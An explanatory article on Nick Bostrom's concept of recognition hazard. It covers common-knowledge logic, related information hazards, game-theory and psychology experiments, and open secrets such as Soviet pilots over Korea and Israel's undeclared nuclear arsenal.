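# Recognition hazard: when publicly acknowledging an open secret does harm

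## What a recognition hazard is, and how it differs from unveiling hazard and other types

A recognition hazard is the risk that someone will ruin a group's useful pretence by publicly stating a fact the group already knows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), a long catalogue of the ways true information can do harm. Most entries concern people who find something out, such as an enemy who gets hold of a blueprint or a mother who learns that her son has died. With a recognition hazard, the people concerned already know the awkward fact, and the harm comes when they can no longer act as if they didn't.

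A recognition hazard is a type of information hazard. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it, so the term doesn't cover harmful lies and errors. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, has pointed out that people often mistakenly apply "information hazard" only to information that hurts the person who learns it, such as a film spoiler, when the harm can also fall on third parties. Because a hazard is only a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can count as one even if the technology later turns out to be safe.

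In his paper, Bostrom set out to list and name such harms. He did not try to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and policymakers would need to know both. So even if a disclosure carries a recognition hazard, there may still be excellent reasons to make it.

Bostrom's catalogue sorts hazards both by the form in which information travels, such as detailed data, a general idea or a mere shift of attention, and by their effect. Recognition hazard belongs to the second classification, among the risks to social organisation and markets. Within that group, Bostrom places it under norm hazard, the risk that information will change, for the worse, the matching expectations on which a social norm depends. Honesty in a country with little corruption is such a norm, since people benefit from playing by the rules only as long as they expect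 others to do the same. Pretences also depend on matching expectations, because each person keeps up the act on the basis that the others seem to be keeping it up.

### From private to common knowledge

The distinction between what everyone knows and what everyone knows that everyone knows helps show what a recognition hazard threatens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces it with a class whose instructor will be late. In a simpler version with only two students, Priya and Tom, p stands for "the instructor will be late".

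If the instructor has told only Priya, p is private knowledge. If the instructor has e-mailed each of them separately, everyone in the group knows p, written E(p), and p is shared knowledge ("mutual knowledge" in the Encyclopedia). But E(p) can be true even if Priya doesn't know that Tom knows p. She may well believe that she is the only one who knows.

Now let each of them catch sight of the e-mail on the other's screen, without noticing that the other has done the same. Priya knows that Tom knows, and Tom knows that Priya knows, so everyone knows that everyone knows: E(E(p)). There is still a gap. Priya has no idea that Tom has seen her screen, so she doesn't know that he knows that she knows, and E(E(E(p))) is false. Then Tom says aloud that the instructor will be late. Each of them hears it and can see that the other has heard it, and the gap closes at that level and at every level above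 it. The fact is now common knowledge, written C(p), which is shorthand for an endless series:

C(p) = E(p) and E(E(p)) and E(E(E(p))) and so on.

Tom's remark told Priya nothing new about the instructor. It changed what each of them could take for granted about the other.

The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, explained how people can have it without thinking through an endless series of levels. The levels are things that people have reason to believe, and a single public event can supply all the reasons at once. For this to happen, everyone must know that the event happened, be able to conclude that everyone else knows it too, and be able to infer p from it. They must also assume that the others can reason as they do. A remark made aloud in a small room meets these conditions, unlike two separate e-mails. Robert Aumann,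 a game theorist, independently defined common knowledge in 1976, although a 1967 technical report by Friedell already contained a mathematical treatment.

Sometimes people want the extra levels of knowledge. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown and says that it was his fault. The guest already knows whose fault it was, and the waiter can tell from her glare that she knows. She learns from his words that he knows this. An apology is worth making partly because it removes any doubt about that, whereas people keeping up a pretence would rather leave the doubt in place.

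### Bostrom's definition and the two gentlemen

Bostrom's definition starts from a "social fiction", a pretence that people keep up together although they all know it is false. The fiction lasts only as long as this shared knowledge does not become common knowledge, or as long as nobody acknowledges it in public. The hazard is that a public release of information could ruin the fiction.

A recognition hazard can arise only if everyone already knows p, that is, if E(p) holds. If only one person knew p, the others would be ignorant of it rather than pretending not to know, so "private information gets out" is the wrong summary. Bostrom also leaves open what the released information is about. It can be anything that ends the pretense, and could easily be information about who knows what rather than p itself.

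In the paper's illustration, two gentlemen, A and B, are in a small room when A breaks wind. Both know at once what has happened, so E(p) holds. Each might also know that the other knows, so E(E(p)) may hold too. They then start to cooperate. B behaves as if nothing had happened. A must not let on that he knows that B knows, so he waits a little and remarks that the room seems rather overheated. This gives B a reason to open the window or leave that has nothing to do with p. For the scene, Bostrom cites the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose 1959 work treated everyday behaviour as a kind of performance.

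The pretence would end if A said "excuse me", if B asked a direct question, or if a third man walked in and asked loudly which of them it was, even though neither A nor B would learn anything about p. Opening the window leaves the pretence intact. B does it because of p, and A can probably guess that, but both can keep treating it as a response to the heat. On Bostrom's account, the incident becomes a painful faux pas only when some information amounts to a public acknowledgement or forces one.

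### Common knowledge without acknowledgement

Bostrom joins common knowledge and public acknowledgement with an "or" and does not discuss how they are related. The example of the two gentlemen suggests that there can be common knowledge without public acknowledgement. A makes his remark about the heat, and B gets up rather promptly. A can infer that B saw the point, and B can infer that A expected him to see it. If both are reasonably sharp, it is hard to say which level of knowing what the other knows is still missing, yet the pretence is intact.

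In *The Structure of Open Secrets*, the MIT philosopher Sam Berstler treats this as the normal condition of an open secret. In one case, a mother and her son come home to find the father passed out on the couch among empty bottles. They clean up in silence and don't mention it the next day, and the scene repeats throughout the boy's childhood. Each sees the bottles and sees the other seeing them, which is one of the best sources of common knowledge, so C(p) holds even though nobody has acknowledged anything. A social norm against acknowledging p sustains the fiction, and people enforce such norms through gossip, shame and cold looks.

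MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* (2024) follows everyday usage, in which an open secret is a fact that is widely known and never acknowledged. Berstler's definition is stricter. The claim must be true, most of the group must jointly believe it, there must be a norm against acknowledging it, and both the joint belief and the norm must themselves be open secrets. This last condition makes the silence very hard to break. Berstler imagines a family in which everyone knows that a grandmother's will unfairly favours one son. When a cousin asks whether they can talk openly about the will, the reply is that they already are.

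Acknowledgement is hard to define. Berstler, building on Goffman, proposes that one acknowledges p by defining the social interaction as one in which p is the case. In plainer terms, a public acknowledgement is an open statement or act after which the people concerned can no longer behave as if they did not know. Using certain words is not always enough, since a relative who protests that calling the will unfair is a vicious smear still upholds the norm against acknowledging that it is unfair. A person can also acknowledge a fact without directly asserting it, as when someone says "Dad is no longer an alcoholic" and so acknowledges that he was one. And people can act on a fact without acknowledging it. For example, two colleagues at a party may drift towards a man they know to be a harasser so that their presence interrupts him, without saying why.

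Acknowledgement without common knowledge seems unlikely in a small group, because an open statement in front of everybody is the sort of event that produces C(p). It can happen in a large group. When a ministry confirms in a press release what every journalist already knew, many citizens will miss the release, and nobody can be sure who has read it. The fact is not strictly common knowledge, but the ministry has acknowledged it and will find it hard to go back to pretending.

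So Bostrom's "or" covers two kinds of fiction. Some depend on doubt about what other people know. If A were unsure whether B had noticed, that doubt would help A keep his composure, and a third party could remove it by telling him privately that B had. Other fictions survive full common knowledge and end only when someone openly acknowledges the truth. The silence about the father's drinking is one of these, and the gentlemen's pretense probably is too, given where Bostrom locates the hazard. Privately telling the people involved who knows what would not end either pretense, because they all already know it is one.

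The harm of acknowledging an open secret does not by itself justify keeping up the pretence. Berstler allows that some silences are kind, or at least prudent. Confronting the favoured son would only cause a scene and make him withdraw from the family. If a gossip has told a whole office about a colleague's harmless but embarrassing hobby, it may be best for the others never to mention it. But norms of silence also stop groups from pooling evidence about a problem or deliberating about what to do, and Berstler calls such norms "often moral disasters". This fits Bostrom's framework, in which information that leads the police to a criminal is a hazard to the criminal, even though the harm it does may be entirely right. Likewise, ending a pretence that shelters a wrongdoer may harm the wrongdoer and still be right.

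### Unveiling hazard

Silence can also hide a fact that nobody knows. Berstler describes a family who never discuss the president's immigration policy at holiday gatherings. Each of them finds the policy appalling but believes that all the others support it. If one of them spoke up, the rest would learn that they agree. There is no recognition hazard here, because the family had no shared knowledge to acknowledge. We can distinguish recognition hazard from related hazards by asking how people's beliefs change when the information comes out.

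An unveiling hazard arises when a market or policy works because people don't know certain facts about their own prospects, and they then learn those facts. The name alludes to the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what social order people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in it. Bostrom's main example is insurance.

Suppose each person in a large group has 10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of losing 7,500. Each person's utility is the square root of their wealth, so an extra unit of money matters less to someone who already has more. Without insurance, a person has a 9 in 10 chance of ending with 10,000 (utility 100) and a 1 in 10 chance of ending with 2,500 (utility 50), for an average utility of 95. A fair premium equals the expected loss, 750. Anyone who pays it ends with 9,250 whatever happens, which gives a utility of about 96.2, so everyone buys insurance.

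Now suppose a perfectly accurate test identifies the losers before anyone buys a policy, and insurers see the results too. People who are safe no longer need insurance, and no insurer will cover the others for less than 7,500, the amount it is certain to pay out, so the market closes. Nine people in ten end with a utility of 100, which is 3.8 more than with insurance, and the tenth ends with 50, which is 46.2 less. The average returns to 95. Before the test, each person would have paid up to 225 on top of the premium to prevent it, because having 9,025 for certain gives them a utility of exactly 95. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who published an early example in 1971.

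Bostrom adds that the test does harm because insurance moves money from the lucky to the unlucky as well as reducing uncertainty. Selfish people agree to that transfer only while they don't know which they are. If insurance only reduced uncertainty, the test would make it both impossible and unnecessary, and nobody would be worse off.

A warning can also be useful. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, weighs the damage that public information does to insurance markets against the help it gives to people who can react to it, and finds that either can be larger. In the calculation above, the losers cannot act on their warning. If it let them cut the loss from 7,500 to about 6,200, the average would return to 96.2 and the test would do no harm on balance.

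Bostrom finds the same pattern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Players who don't know how many rounds are left have reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds. Once they know which round is the last, they will betray each other in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

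In these cases somebody was ignorant, and the harm begins when they learn the truth, even in private. If the testing company sent each result by private letter to the customer and the insurer, the insurance market would still close. B, by contrast, already knew that A had broken wind, so he would learn nothing from a private letter about it.

### Asymmetry, attention and embarrassment

If customers can see their test results but insurers can't, the insurance example becomes an information asymmetry hazard, which is the risk of market failure when one party to a transaction can gain information that the others lack. At a premium of 750, only the people who are going to lose will buy, so the insurer pays out ten times what it takes in and has to raise the premium to 7,500. Bostrom's other example is the used car market, in which buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a price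 that the owners of good cars refuse. Telling everybody would help there, because the problem is that the two sides know different things, whereas telling everybody is what does the harm in a recognition hazard.

Attention hazard is easier to confuse with recognition hazard, because the information is already out in both cases. It is the risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous idea or fact that is already available. Bostrom explains that an adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, and a public debate about defending against viral attacks, for example, may lead an attacker to see viruses as a promising place to look. The attacker can read the debate alone, without telling anyone or knowing who else has read it, so the hazard doesn't require E(p), let alone C(p), and there is no pretence for the debate to spoil. One announcement can carry both hazards. An official who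 confirms an unacknowledged weapons programme may end a diplomatic fiction and also give a saboteur a target.

The example of the two gentlemen overlaps with embarrassment hazard, which Bostrom defines as the risk of distress or lost reputation when embarrassing facts about oneself come out, because acknowledgement would embarrass A. In most cases of embarrassment hazard, the audience learns the fact, as when a stranger reads a diary. B already knows it, and A avoids embarrassment only because B pretends not to. Acknowledging an open secret can also cause other kinds of harm. Between two hostile governments, for example, a pretence of not knowing may allow one of them to leave an attack unanswered.

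## Why public acknowledgement changes behaviour when everyone already knows

Public acknowledgement can change what people do even when they learn nothing new about the fact itself. It can make ignoring an affront too damaging, and it can give people the confidence to drop a pretence together.

### Forcing a response

Suppose A has insulted B, and both know it. To use invented numbers, B would lose 4 in a quarrel and A would lose 5. If nobody has acknowledged the insult, B loses only 1 by letting it pass, for the private annoyance, so B lets it pass.

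Then someone mentions the affront while both of them are present. B would now lose 6 by letting it pass, because B would look like someone anyone can affront without consequence. B would still lose only 4 by answering, so B answers.

| | B's loss from letting it pass | B's loss from answering | What B does | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacknowledged | 1 | 4 | Lets it pass | 1 |
| Acknowledged | 6 | 4 | Answers, which costs A 5 | 9 |

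Both people end up worse off. B avoids losing the 6 by retaliating. Since A and B both gain from silence, the person most likely to break it is a bystander who would lose nothing, or someone who wants the quarrel. Governments can also be in B's position, as the US government was when it kept quiet about the Soviet pilots its airmen were fighting in the Korean War.

Acknowledgement changes what B does only if it raises B's loss from letting the affront pass above B's loss from answering it. If B lost 3 by letting the affront pass after acknowledgement, B would still let it pass, and the joint loss would rise only from 1 to 3. If B had stood to lose 5 from the start, B would have answered without any acknowledgement, and there would have been no pretence to ruin.

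In *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (2010), the psychologists Lee and Pinker suggest that an explicit statement can have much worse consequences than a hint because people use it as the place to draw a line, since everyone can tell when somebody has crossed it. A woman can go on treating a man as a friend despite his suggestive remarks, until an unmistakable proposition obliges her to accept or reject him. A blunt request can therefore make the hearer enforce a rule that she would have preferred to leave alone.

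### Dropping the pretence together

In "The Emperor's New Clothes", the boy who cries out that the emperor is naked tells the crowd nothing they can't already see. Pinker opens *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) with this story and argues that common knowledge mainly changes people's ability to coordinate.

Take two courtiers, again with invented numbers. A courtier who goes on admiring the clothes gets 2, whatever the other does. If both of them laugh, each gets 3. A courtier who laughs alone gets −5. Let q be the probability that the other courtier will laugh. Laughing is then worth, on average,

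3q − 5(1 − q) = 8q − 5,

which is at least 2 only if q is at least 7/8. A courtier who thinks the other is as likely to laugh as not expects −1 from laughing, and keeps admiring. One who is 95% sure expects 2.6, and laughs.

Here q measures what the other courtier will do, not what he knows. Even if it were common knowledge between them that the emperor is naked, each might still expect the other to keep bowing, and then each does best to bow. A family can stay silent about a father's drinking for years in the same way. The boy's cry helps because it gives everyone a moment at which to laugh and a reason to expect that others will.

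The courtiers gain 1 each from laughing together, but this doesn't count the emperor, who relied on the pretence. With two courtiers, the total falls if he loses more than 2; with a thousand, he would have to lose more than 1,000. A forced response hurts both A and B, whereas a joint withdrawal benefits the people who coordinate and harms whoever needed them to keep pretending. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* quotes an example from the psychologist Kyle Thomas and colleagues in which the loser is a dictator, who can have a lone protester shot but may have to flee from a million.

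### Messengers and loudspeakers

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas and colleagues tested whether people coordinate more readily when they have common knowledge. Across four experiments, 1,033 people played bakers and butchers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do that only if the price of hot dogs was high enough.

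The researchers varied how news of the price arrived. With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker, who did not know whether the butcher had heard. With shared knowledge, the messenger told both, and the baker knew that the butcher had heard. In one version, the butcher also knew that the baker had heard. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Thomas said in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of people tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. Pinker, a co-author, put the figures at about 10%, just under half and about 90% in a 2016 address to the Association for Psychological Science, according to APS's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

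The important step for recognition hazards is from shared to common knowledge, because both players know the price before and after it. The loudspeaker raised the share of people willing to take the risk from about half to between 85% and 90%, even though bakers with shared knowledge already knew the price and knew that the butcher knew it. But nobody in the game was pretending not to know, and nobody lost anything when the players coordinated. The result supports the general point that a public signal makes people more confident about what others will do, but we can't infer from it how often such a signal would end a real open secret.

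About half the players took the risk on shared knowledge alone. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) found that people can be badly overconfident when they have to work out for themselves that they lack common knowledge. In the game its 802 participants played, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They do best if both go to the canteen, slightly less well if both go to their offices, and very badly if they split up. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office.

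Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that their colleague will arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so the office is the safer choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't rule out that their colleague will arrive at 8:50 and reason this way. The same argument applies at 8:30 and at every earlier time. Two people who arrive early may both know that they are both early, and each may even know that the other knows it, but this never becomes common knowledge. They can be certain of never being split up only if both always choose the office.

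That strategy would have left each of the 680 online players with $9.80 of their initial $10. On average they kept $2.36, and more than half of them lost everything. Players typically switched from the canteen to the office around 8:50, and those who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that the canteen was safe. Students on a university course about multi-agent systems made the same mistake, although fewer of them lost everything.

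The two experiments suggest that people respond strongly to a public announcement but often fail to notice when there hasn't been one. Thomas and colleagues told players who knew what, whereas Bolander and colleagues left players to deduce it, as people usually must with real open secrets. Someone who has exchanged a few knowing looks with colleagues may conclude that a fact is already out, speak up alone and suffer the equivalent of the canteen experiment's −5. If enough people hear the remark, it may become the public acknowledgement that ends the pretence.

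### Embarrassment and innuendo

Thomas, Peter DeScioli and Pinker ran the closest test of Bostrom's two gentlemen, reported in *Common knowledge, coordination, and the logic of self-conscious emotions* (2018). They asked people to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" for a panel of judges, whom the singers could see on what they thought was a live video feed but was really a recording. Some singers knew that the judges had heard them but believed the judges didn't know they were visible. Other singers believed the judges knew the singers could see them.

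According to APS, singing embarrassed both groups, but the second group much more. Both groups believed the judges had heard the performance, so the difference came from what the singers thought the judges knew about them. APS's *The Self-Conscious Emotions* (2018), the programme of a conference session where Thomas spoke, describes the same effect for shame.

This fits Bostrom's example, where A's discomfort depends on more than whether B noticed. But the singers and judges had no pretence to keep up, and nobody said anything to end one. So the experiment is better evidence that common knowledge causes embarrassment than that open acknowledgement adds to it.

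Lee and Pinker tested something closer to public acknowledgement by comparing hints with blunt speech. In one experiment, 31 Harvard undergraduates read about a driver offering a police officer a bribe, a man propositioning a woman and a professor threatening a student. Each request came in four phrasings, from vague to explicit. All but one student judged that the officer would be 100% certain that the explicit offer was a bribe. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer was 99%.

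Lee and Pinker read this single percentage point as a sign that people treat explicit speech as a separate category. The questionnaire may have exaggerated the pattern, because it offered 99% and 100% as separate answers next to a broad band from 51% to 98%, and every student saw all four phrasings. A student who wanted to mark the veiled bribe as slightly less clear could easily circle 99%.

The results for nested beliefs are harder to explain away. The students also judged how sure the driver would be that the officer had understood, how sure the officer would be about the driver's view of this, and so on. Lee and Pinker multiplied the answers, so doubt at one level carried over to the next. Three levels at 90% each, for example, would give about 73%. Certainty stayed close to 100% at every level with the explicit bribe, but fell at each level with the hints, and faster for the vaguer ones.

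Indirect speech also seemed to spare people from having to respond. The students thought that the man and woman would find it easier to resume their friendship after a hint than after an explicit proposition. Lee and Pinker then asked 83 online respondents how the woman would react if she was attracted to the man, and if his approach offended her. For every hint, the respondents thought an attracted woman was more likely to accept than an offended woman was to show her offence openly. The forced-response mechanism predicts this result, because an offended hearer can let a hint pass even if she has understood it.

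Lee and Pinker predicted that a hint would become less clear as it travelled by gossip, but the students thought a friend who heard about it later would be more certain of the man's meaning than the woman herself. So a hint may do more to protect the relationship between two people than to keep outsiders from knowing what happened.

These are all judgements about imaginary characters. They show what people expect others to think and feel, which probably affects whether people speak up. They can't show what a real officer would do if offered a bribe, or whether the woman would stay friends with the man. Pinker also co-wrote the hot dog and singing studies, so much of the evidence that common knowledge has a special effect comes from one circle of researchers. Bolander and colleagues worked separately, and their results give less support to the idea that people can tell common knowledge from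 shared knowledge.

### Does anyone really have common knowledge?

One philosophical objection is that nobody ever has true common knowledge, so it can hardly explain why pretences collapse. Common knowledge requires an endless series of levels, which no finite mind can hold. Even in a small room, people may have slight doubts about what the others saw or heard. The philosopher Harvey Lederman made a sceptical case of this kind in 2018.

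Doubt about whether a message arrived can prevent coordination. In an example from Bolander and colleagues, two hikers, Agnes and Bertram, have agreed to meet at the top of a mountain and have split their overnight equipment between their packs. Both see bad weather coming. Agnes texts Bertram to suggest meeting at the base instead, but the signal is poor, so she asks him to confirm. He does, and then wonders whether his confirmation arrived. Whoever sent the last text always has this doubt, so no finite number of texts makes it completely safe to head for the base. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in a game of this type that perfectly rational players would keep to the worse plan however many messages got through.

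A calculation shows why a long chain of messages helps so little. Suppose that each text has a 1 in 10 chance of going missing and that every text that arrives gets a reply. If Agnes hears nothing back, either her text went missing (probability 0.1) or it arrived and the reply went missing (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Bertram never got her text is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, even though only 1 text in 10 goes missing.

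A public statement can be slightly unreliable without causing this problem. In 1989, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced certainty with a weaker condition called common p-belief. An event meets this condition when everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. *Beyond unison*, an article on joint music-making, explains that common p-belief with p close to 1 supports roughly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge.

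Suppose the palace is noisy, and each courtier who hears the boy is 90% sure that the other heard him too. Each plans to laugh if he hears the boy. A courtier who hears him then expects 8 × 0.9 − 5 = 2.2 from laughing, which is more than the 2 he would get from admiring the clothes, so he laughs. If he were only 80% sure, he would expect 1.4 and keep quiet. The required probability depends on the payoffs, and in this game 7/8 is enough.

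Common p-belief allows for doubt, but it still has infinitely many levels. Lewis argued that a single public event can supply them all at once. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested whether people draw that inference in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. On their account, people work out a few levels when they need to, and otherwise rely on what Pinker describes in his book as the simple intuition that something is "out there".

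In the first of two studies, 60 people read short stories about Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, they see a car crash together. In the asymmetrical version, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and adds that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that Sally has heard. The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 levels of Sally knowing that Edward knows that Sally knows, and so on. Since nobody could follow it, participants chose between three commentators. One thought the characters had this knowledge however many levels there were, another thought they didn't, and the third thought there was no way to tell.

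For public events, 63.3% of participants agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when the information was asymmetrical. In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 17.5% when bookshelves hid them from each other.

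Participants also rated how confident they were about shallower levels. In the first study, their average confidence for public events fell only from 76.2% at two levels to 72.5% at six. We would expect a steeper fall if they had worked through the levels one at a time. They seem instead to have inferred the deeper levels from the fact that the event was public. Roughly a fifth of them also made the canteen players' mistake, by crediting the characters with endless mutual awareness that the characters did not have.

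The samples are small, and participants judged fictional people who had nothing to hide. The studies therefore support an account of how people recognise common knowledge, but they don't test what people do once they have it.

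## Open secrets in war, diplomacy and abuse, and who is harmed when they end

Unlike the people in those experiments, someone in a real open secret usually has something to hide, and the people with the most at stake often don't know the secret. To sort such cases, it helps to ask who already knew, what an acknowledgement would add, what harm people feared or suffered, and who bore it.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

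In November 1950, Soviet pilots began fighting American pilots near the border between China and North Korea. China had just entered the Korean War and had no air force to protect the bridges its troops were crossing. In American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby describes how Stalin tried to hide the Soviet pilots. They wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and had to stay away from territory held by UN forces, where a crash would have given them away. They also had orders to speak Korean over the radio, but the Americans soon heard them speaking Russian.

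By early 1952, US intelligence agencies were describing a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reports that the CIA thought up to 30,000 Russians were involved, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. The US government said nothing in public, and the documents stayed classified for half a century.

The political scientist Austin Carson made this episode central to his book *Secret Wars* (2018), which argues that the two governments were cooperating to keep the war small. On his account, a limited war can grow because voters and politicians demand retaliation for an open provocation, or because each side misreads the other's moves as the start of something bigger. Secrecy reduces the first risk by hiding the provocation from people who would demand retaliation, and the second by showing the enemy that the government is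 willing to fight but wants limits. An enemy that detects the intervention and keeps quiet shows that it wants limits too. In an earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson used Goffman's image of a theatre to describe the two powers as fighting "backstage", where they could break the limits they observed in front of the audience.

According to Weathersby, President Truman had the same motive. He feared that Americans would call for war against the Soviet Union, which had signed a mutual defence treaty with China in February 1950.

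Both governments already knew about the pilots. If Truman had announced what his intelligence agencies knew, neither government would have learned anything new about the pilots, but each could no longer have treated the other's silence as a sign of restraint. That was the recognition hazard in Bostrom's sense. The announcement would also have caused an outcry among the American public, but this danger was not a recognition hazard, because the public did not already know about the pilots.

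US involvement in Afghanistan in the 1980s is a clearer example of an open secret, because the press covered it widely while Washington declined to acknowledge it. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), an exchange between Carson and three reviewers, Carson concedes that such coverage weakens the protection against escalation but says some protection remains.

His evidence comes from archives on four wars, in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers, reports that the theory is right about both the outcome and the reasoning in 12 of 16 interventions. But he finds it hard to see why hawks would have had enough influence to bring about a wider war if it would so plainly have been ruinous for everyone. He suspects that the great powers kept quiet about these wars because they could tolerate losing them, and he doubts that they would keep quiet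 about a war over Taiwan. If so, the silence may have been partly a result of their reluctance to escalate rather than the cause of it.

Dan Reiter, another reviewer, notes that whether an intervention can stay hidden also depends on military needs. China had to send a huge force to save North Korea, so it could not act covertly, although it called its soldiers "volunteers". The third reviewer, Jessica Weeks, objects that leaders care about staying in office. A president who conceals a fight may look weak, and will look worse if the concealment leaks. She adds that leaders help create the escalation risks they use secrecy to manage. Carson replies that starting a world war is rarely a good way to stay in power, and that opponents and third parties also affect the risk.

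Nobody can check what an announcement would have done, since no president made one at the time. The feared harm was grave and would have fallen on soldiers and civilians in several countries who had no part in the pretence. But the silence also harmed American voters, who had to judge the war without knowing whom their airmen were fighting. Winter-Levy notes that Carson says little about how we should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public for such a reason.

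### Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Its officials say only that it will not be the first country to introduce them to the Middle East. This policy, known as opacity or ambiguity, rests partly on an understanding with the United States. On 26 September 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met alone, and no record of what they said has surfaced. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel and Nuclear Opacity* (2006), the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr infer that the two leaders agreed the United States would tolerate Israel's nuclear weapons, and not press Israel about them, as long as Israel did not test them or declare that it had them.

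Almost everyone with an interest in the matter knows that Israel has nuclear weapons. A formal US intelligence estimate concluded in 1974 that Israel had already produced them, and in 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs of weapon components. Other governments say so openly. "Everyone knows," an Arab League official told reporters in 2006. Israel can keep up the pretence despite such remarks because the acknowledgement that matters is its own or, failing that, the US government's.

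Defenders of opacity mainly fear that an announcement would push other countries towards the bomb. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, makes this argument in CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026). Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control scholar who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, thinks that opacity has reduced the pressure on states such as Egypt to follow Israel. An Egyptian government can tolerate an unannounced weapon more easily than it can explain to its citizens why it is doing nothing about a declared one. An admission might also trigger US sanctions or arms embargoes designed for countries that seek the bomb, and Washington would find it more awkward to tell others not to build one.

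A threat by the Arab League is the best evidence that acknowledgement itself matters. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but Israel has not. In March 2008, the League announced that Arab states would withdraw from the treaty as soon as Israel said it had nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Arab League will call for leaving nuclear treaty*. The League already believed that Israel had them, so the threat depended on the admission itself. As in the earlier insult example, acknowledgement would force a response, but here the response was announced in advance. Still, such a threat is easy to make, and its purpose may have been to keep Israel quiet.

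In an interview with German television on 11 December 2006, Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert came close to acknowledging that Israel had nuclear weapons. He objected to comparing Iran with countries that did not threaten to destroy anyone, and he named America, France, Israel and Russia as he spoke of Iran "aspiring to have nuclear weapons". *Mounting Calls For UN Action Over Israeli Nuclear Arms* (Zayan, 2006) collected the reactions. Iran called the remark a confession and asked for action at the UN. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, demanded sanctions. The Arab League wanted Israel to open its nuclear facilities.

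The Arab states then wrote to the UN, which circulated their letter as *Identical letters dated 27 February 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Kuwait* (2007). They said Olmert's statement was no surprise, but that it mattered because no Israeli of such high rank had made one before.

Israel's government took the remark back at once. RFE/RL (2006) reported a spokesman's explanation that Olmert had meant to list democracies, and Olmert repeated the usual formula the next day. The retraction can't have fooled many people, but it gave other governments a way to carry on as before. When the Arab League made its threat in 2008, it still described an Israeli announcement as a future event, which suggests that its members had chosen not to count Olmert's words as one. No Arab state left the treaty over them. The Gulf monarchies announced a joint study of nuclear energy on 10 December, the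 day before the interview (Arab News, 2006), so Olmert's remark did not prompt it.

The episode is therefore evidence against the idea that any slip will set off a regional crisis. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a deliberate declaration, because Israel could not explain one away and other governments could not pretend to have misheard it.

Critics of opacity have become more insistent since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That May, 30 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging the administration to speak openly about Israel's nuclear capabilities (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). They pointed out that American forces were fighting beside Israel, that Iran had targeted Israel's nuclear site at Dimona with missiles, and that Congress did not know what might lead Israel to use a nuclear weapon. They also argued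 that Washington cannot have a coherent policy on Iranian or Saudi nuclear plans while it is silent about Israel's arsenal. They offered to pass an exemption from sanctions, as Congress once did for India.

These complaints call for different remedies. Congress could learn about Israel's red lines in a closed briefing, which would leave the pretence intact. Addressing the complaint about coherent policy does require public candour, because it concerns what American officials can say to other countries. Answering the letter's many questions about warheads, launchers and plans for nuclear use would disclose far more than an acknowledgement would. It could give Israel's enemies new information, which is a separate hazard.

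Some of the critics are Israelis, or write with Israel's interests in mind. Cohen and Burr object that this secrecy undermines democratic accountability, and Lewis expected Olmert's slip to affect Israeli democracy more than Israel's neighbours. An Israeli columnist complained at the time that the prime minister had just announced what military censors threatened journalists for hinting at. An analysis from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, argues for a gradual move to "selective nuclear disclosure" on the grounds that more explicit threats would deter Iran better.

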